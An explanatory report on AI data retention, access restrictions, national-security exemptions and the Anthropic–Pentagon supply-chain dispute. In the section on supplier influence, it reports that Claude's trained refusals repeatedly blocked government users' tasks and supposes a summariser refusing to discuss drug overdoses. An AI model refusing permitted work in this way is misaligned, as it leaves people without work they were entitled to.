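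Before June 2026, business customers with sensitive data could often get *zero data retention*, meaning the provider normally deletes each request and its answer straight away. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it began keeping all of the models' traffic for at least 30 days. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports that this rule overrode existing zero-retention agreements and also applied to customers who reached the models through another company's cloud. In an announcement quoted in lebovic's forum thread *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, Anthropic said it wouldn't use the data to train new models and would log all human access to it.

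Keeping prompts for 30 days wasn't unusual. OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure cloud already kept business customers' prompts for up to that long to look for abuse, but approved customers could opt out. Even with zero retention, Anthropic could keep content that broke its rules for up to two years. The new rule mainly removed the opt-out, so the customers who needed it most, such as hospitals and banks, had to use older models or accept the storage.

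### What a month of records exposes

A provider can't leak or hand over a conversation it no longer has. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to the internet, with more than a million log entries that included users' chats.

Courts can also make a provider keep data for longer than it promised. In May 2025 a US judge in the New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had deleted themselves. The general duty lasted until late September. It did not apply to business customers with zero-retention agreements, which is fairly direct evidence that those agreements protect people. Anthropic's 30-day retention period is also a minimum, since its *Covered Models* allows longer storage for a safety investigation or a legal duty. Intelligence agencies'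 powers to demand data apply to any data that is still stored.

Suppose that the hospital's summariser handles 400 records a day. If an intruder reaches the stored copies and can also copy new ones as they arrive, the number of records exposed is roughly

400 × (days of storage + days before someone stops the intruder).

A thief who has access for one day gets 12,400 records if the service keeps them for 30 days, and 3,200 if it keeps them for seven. An intruder who goes unnoticed for a year gets 158,000 records with 30-day storage and 148,800 with seven-day storage, only 6% fewer. Shorter storage therefore does little against a patient state attacker, though it protects well against a quick theft.

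People may also change what they ask an AI service if they think someone might read their questions. Jon Penney, a legal scholar, found in 2016 that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after the 2013 revelations about American surveillance. The timing is consistent with a reaction to the revelations, though he couldn't rule out every other cause. A patient who stops asking a health chatbot about HIV for fear of being monitored loses a source of information, even if nobody ever reads the questions.

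### Letting customers hold the logs

OpenAI and Anthropic have since looked for ways to detect misuse without holding business customers' data. On 19 August 2026 OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for patterns across related requests and sends the company only a narrow warning signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Anthropic followed with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which it designed with more than 100 customers.

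| Arrangement | Who stores the conversations | Who receives warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's default for its strongest models | Anthropic, for at least 30 days | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's EFS, with customer-owned storage | The customer, in its own cloud account | The customer |
| OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Nobody at OpenAI | OpenAI, without the conversations |

Anthropic's 30-day data retention default still covers every version up to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, so the headline of CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* overstates the change. Eligible organisations can use the Fable models without retention for internal work until they move to EFS, but Anthropic can withdraw this option. EFS was due to reach customers in phases from autumn 2026.

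EFS works well when someone has stolen a hospital's login, because the hospital wants to know about the theft and has staff who may lawfully read the records. It works less well if the customer is a front company for an intelligence service, since the warnings would go to the attacker. Here, Anthropic would presumably need to check who its customers are and run something like the real-time filters it keeps on for customers with the temporary zero-retention option. Anthropic gives no figures comparing how many attacks EFS and its own storage would catch. A clinic without a cloud account or a security team may have no practical choice but the default, although its patients' records are just as sensitive as a large hospital's.

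### Country blocks and nationality checks

Providers also try to keep hostile states out by refusing customers from certain places. In July 2024 OpenAI began blocking software connections from countries and territories it doesn't serve, including mainland China and Hong Kong. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies that are more than half owned by firms from places such as China, wherever those customers operate.

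The simplest location check looks up a connection's internet address, which shows roughly where it enters the public network. The address doesn't show a person's nationality, and anyone can change their apparent location by going through a server in another country. The Chinese state group in Anthropic's 2025 report used Claude even though Anthropic didn't offer it in China. Location checks make an attacker's work a little harder, but users in a blocked country who obey the rules lose the service completely.

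The best-documented mistakes involve older kinds of software. In December 2018 the workplace chat service Slack closed the accounts of people its systems had linked to Iran and other sanctioned places. Some of them lived in countries such as Canada and had only visited Iran. Slack apologised and restored the accounts it had closed by mistake. In July 2019 GitHub, where programmers store and share code, restricted developers in Iran, Syria and Crimea because of American sanctions. It restored full service in Iran about 18 months later, in January 2021, after the US government gave it a licence.

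A stricter provider can ask for identity documents. In April 2025 OpenAI introduced an ID check for organisations that wanted access to some of its advanced models, and the ID had to be issued by the government of a country OpenAI supports. Such a check makes it harder to open hundreds of false accounts, though a spy with a second passport from a supported country can still pass it. It also excludes a refugee whose passport has expired, and it creates another collection of documents that could be stolen.

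Employers have already had trouble with such checks. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the US Justice Department found that its export-control checks had discriminated against some non-citizens, for example by demanding foreign passports from permanent residents. Ordinary US export rules generally treat permanent residents and recognised refugees like citizens, so the company could have used a narrower check. In September 2025 NASA confirmed that it had cut off Chinese nationals from its buildings and networks, including people with valid US visas who had been contributing to its research. NASA cited security but didn't accuse them individually of anything. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models used the same broad test.

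Journalists and aid workers are especially likely to lose access because their work takes them to blocked countries. A reporter may hide her location from local police with the same technique a spy uses to hide from the provider. An aid worker who translates medical instructions with an AI model may lose access when crossing a border, with no time to appeal. A provider could approve known news and aid organisations before their staff travel. Governments can help by writing exemptions into the rules, as the UN Security Council did in December 2022 when it exempted humanitarian work from its asset freezes.

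### When the law exempts national security

The EU's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public agency or a private company runs them. The act's bans on practices such as social scoring don't apply to these systems, and people affected by them can't use the act to get an explanation of certain high-risk decisions or to complain to a regulator. If an intelligence service's risk-scoring tool also screens applicants at a benefits office, the act covers only the screening.

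The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its own AI convention for signature in September 2024. Its exemption is looser in one respect, since governments needn't apply the convention to activities "related to" protecting national security, even if the system has other uses. The convention doesn't cover national defence at all. Exempt security work should still comply with international human rights law and respect democratic institutions.

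In Europe, the main remaining protection comes from older law. The European Convention on Human Rights protects private life and requires an effective remedy, with no blanket exemption for intelligence services. In 2021, the European Court of Human Rights found that Britain's former system of bulk interception had violated privacy, partly because no independent body approved the interception at the start. The EU's highest court ruled in 2020 that governments must respect EU privacy law when they order telecoms companies to keep everyone's data for national security. An AI provider facing a similar order could argue that the same law applies, but the ruling concerned telecoms companies and may not cover AI providers.

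These rights are hard to use because a person may never learn that an exempt system was involved. Someone refused a job at a power station might be told only the outcome. They can ask the employer for reasons, challenge the decision in a national court, or complain to the body that oversees the intelligence services. That body may be able to read the secret file, but in some countries it will tell the person only that it found nothing unlawful.

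### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier's contract can also limit what a government does with AI. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could select and attack a target by itself. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of how these two limits led to a break between the company and the Pentagon.

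In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but wanted to keep those on surveillance and autonomous weapons. It argued that surveillance law predates what AI can do with large amounts of personal data, and that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon held that the law already sets the limits and that a supplier shouldn't have a veto over military decisions.

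On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. He was thus threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

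The effects went beyond the military. The health department said it would disable Claude, and the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for former soldiers, suspended access. On 2 March, the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, signed the memo that called Anthropic an unacceptable threat. Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk on 3 March. On 4 March, the day the company received the notice, Michael wrote to its chief executive that "we are very close here".

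Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In March, Judge Rita Lin in California provisionally blocked the measures before her. The administration then removed the labels and let government employees and contractors keep using Claude, according to AM 590 The Answer's *Appeals court rebuffs Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*. But in April, the D.C. Circuit appeals court in Washington refused to pause the designation under the other law. MeriTalk reported that this designation still barred contractors from using Anthropic's models on defence contracts.

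The final rulings also went in opposite directions:

| | California, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, which dates from a 2011 defence act | A 2018 act on the security of government technology purchases |
| Whose conduct counts | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
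| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation lawful, by two votes to one |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for criticising it | The government acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Chance to respond | Anthropic should have had one first | A chance afterwards was enough |

The different definitions partly explain why the courts split. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the narrower law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Their disagreement about whether the government retaliated against criticism is harder to reconcile.

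### Is a supplier's influence a security risk?

The government argues that an AI model, unlike a truck, can behave differently depending on what its manufacturer believes. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) notes that Anthropic trains values and refusals into Claude, and that these had stopped it from doing tasks for government users more than once. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation overseas, which made officials worry that the software might stop working when they needed it. The majority decided that good intentions didn't matter under the 2018 act. It also gave little weight to Anthropic's inability to switch off a model it has delivered, because the Pentagon would need new versions and Anthropic would shape each one.

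Two of the judges had already suggested at the May hearing that AI's unpredictability and a lack of trust in the supplier might be enough to justify the supply-risk label, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

The California court considered much of the same evidence but took a different view of the danger. Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts or alter a delivered model, and the Pentagon and its contractors test each new version before using it. The court described one set of refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Before the designation, Anthropic's chief executive had told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the overseas operation. By the end of the case, the government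 accepted that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose inner workings nobody fully understands.

Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in Washington, thought "manipulate" should mean something deceptive and subversive, like the sabotage listed beside it in the act. A company that openly states its limits in a contract would not meet that definition. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly argues that Congress's records point to different threats from the one the majority described.

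The government is right that a supplier's influence is a risk. A hospital has the same problem if the next version of its summariser refuses to discuss drug overdoses. But the risk comes with every supplier that trains its own models. An "all lawful uses" clause doesn't remove it, because a company that signs the clause still trains the next version. The sensible responses are to test each version, keep the old one available and have a second supplier. The Pentagon could also stop buying Claude, which both sides agreed it was free to do.

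The government's best reason for going further was that contractors might build Claude into products it depends on. The California court replied that ordinary purchasing rules can already restrict subcontractors. That reply is incomplete, because one rule the court cited exempts commercial off-the-shelf products, and Claude might count as one. The concern about contractors could therefore justify banning Claude from particular defence systems, but it can't justify Hegseth's order that contractors end all business with Anthropic, which the government conceded had no legal basis.

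The restrictions protected the public less than the argument about them might suggest. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them on the Pentagon and couldn't see whether it obeyed. The surveillance limit also covered only Americans, so a Belgian patient gained nothing from it. Still, a written ban gives officials a reason to refuse an improper request and a court something to enforce. If suppliers can't safely insist on such terms, people have to rely on surveillance laws that Anthropic considers out of date.

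On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for a rehearing, including by the full court. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably take the case, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured presidents' administrations. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* as ongoing in November.

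### Safeguards that could serve both aims

*Published legal grounds.* A government that must state its reasons can still act against a spy, and it is more likely to notice when those reasons are poor. In the California case, the Pentagon's risk memo relied heavily on the claim that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models. The government backed away from this claim after it had to defend its records in court. It had also put the whole record on the public docket, so secrecy can't have been the reason for not telling Anthropic earlier. Where details must stay secret, an agency can usually still publish which law it used, whom the measure covers and when it ends.

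Evidence from telephone records suggests that storing all users' data may help investigators less than they expect. Germany's constitutional court struck down a law requiring blanket storage of call data in 2010, and a study by a Max Planck institute found no sign that police then solved fewer crimes. AI providers' logs might be more useful than call records, because hackers leave different traces from burglars. Providers could test this by reporting how many state operations they detected only because they had data more than a week old. A number close to zero would mean that 30 days of storage is too long, while a high number would give hospitals a better reason to accept it.

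The clearest figures on the effect of independent review come from the FBI's searches for Americans' information in data collected under Section 702, the American law on foreign intelligence. After a special court and the Justice Department found repeated misuse, the FBI tightened its rules on approving searches and giving written reasons for them. Official statistics show that searches fell from almost 3 million in the year to November 2021 to about 119,000 the next year and 5,518 in the year to November 2024. Part of the first drop occurred because a single hunt for the victims of foreign hackers had inflated the 2021 figure. Those searches were meant to protect critical infrastructure, so reviewers also need to check whether stricter rules delay warnings to victims.

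An appeal helps most if the person who hears it can see the evidence and change the result quickly. In 2009 the UN Security Council created an ombudsperson for people on its al-Qaida sanctions list, who often couldn't see the case against them. Most completed requests have ended with the name coming off the list. The rate is high partly because of who chose to apply, but it also means the list contained many people who no longer belonged there or never had.

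An AI provider could offer something similar on a smaller scale. If its systems suspend a hospital's account, a person with authority should review the case within hours, and the hospital should keep limited access in the meantime unless an attack is under way. The D.C. Circuit accepted a hearing after the event, which may suit a defence contractor with lawyers and savings. But a ward that loses its records tool at night can't wait three months for an answer, as Anthropic did before the Pentagon rejected its request to reconsider.
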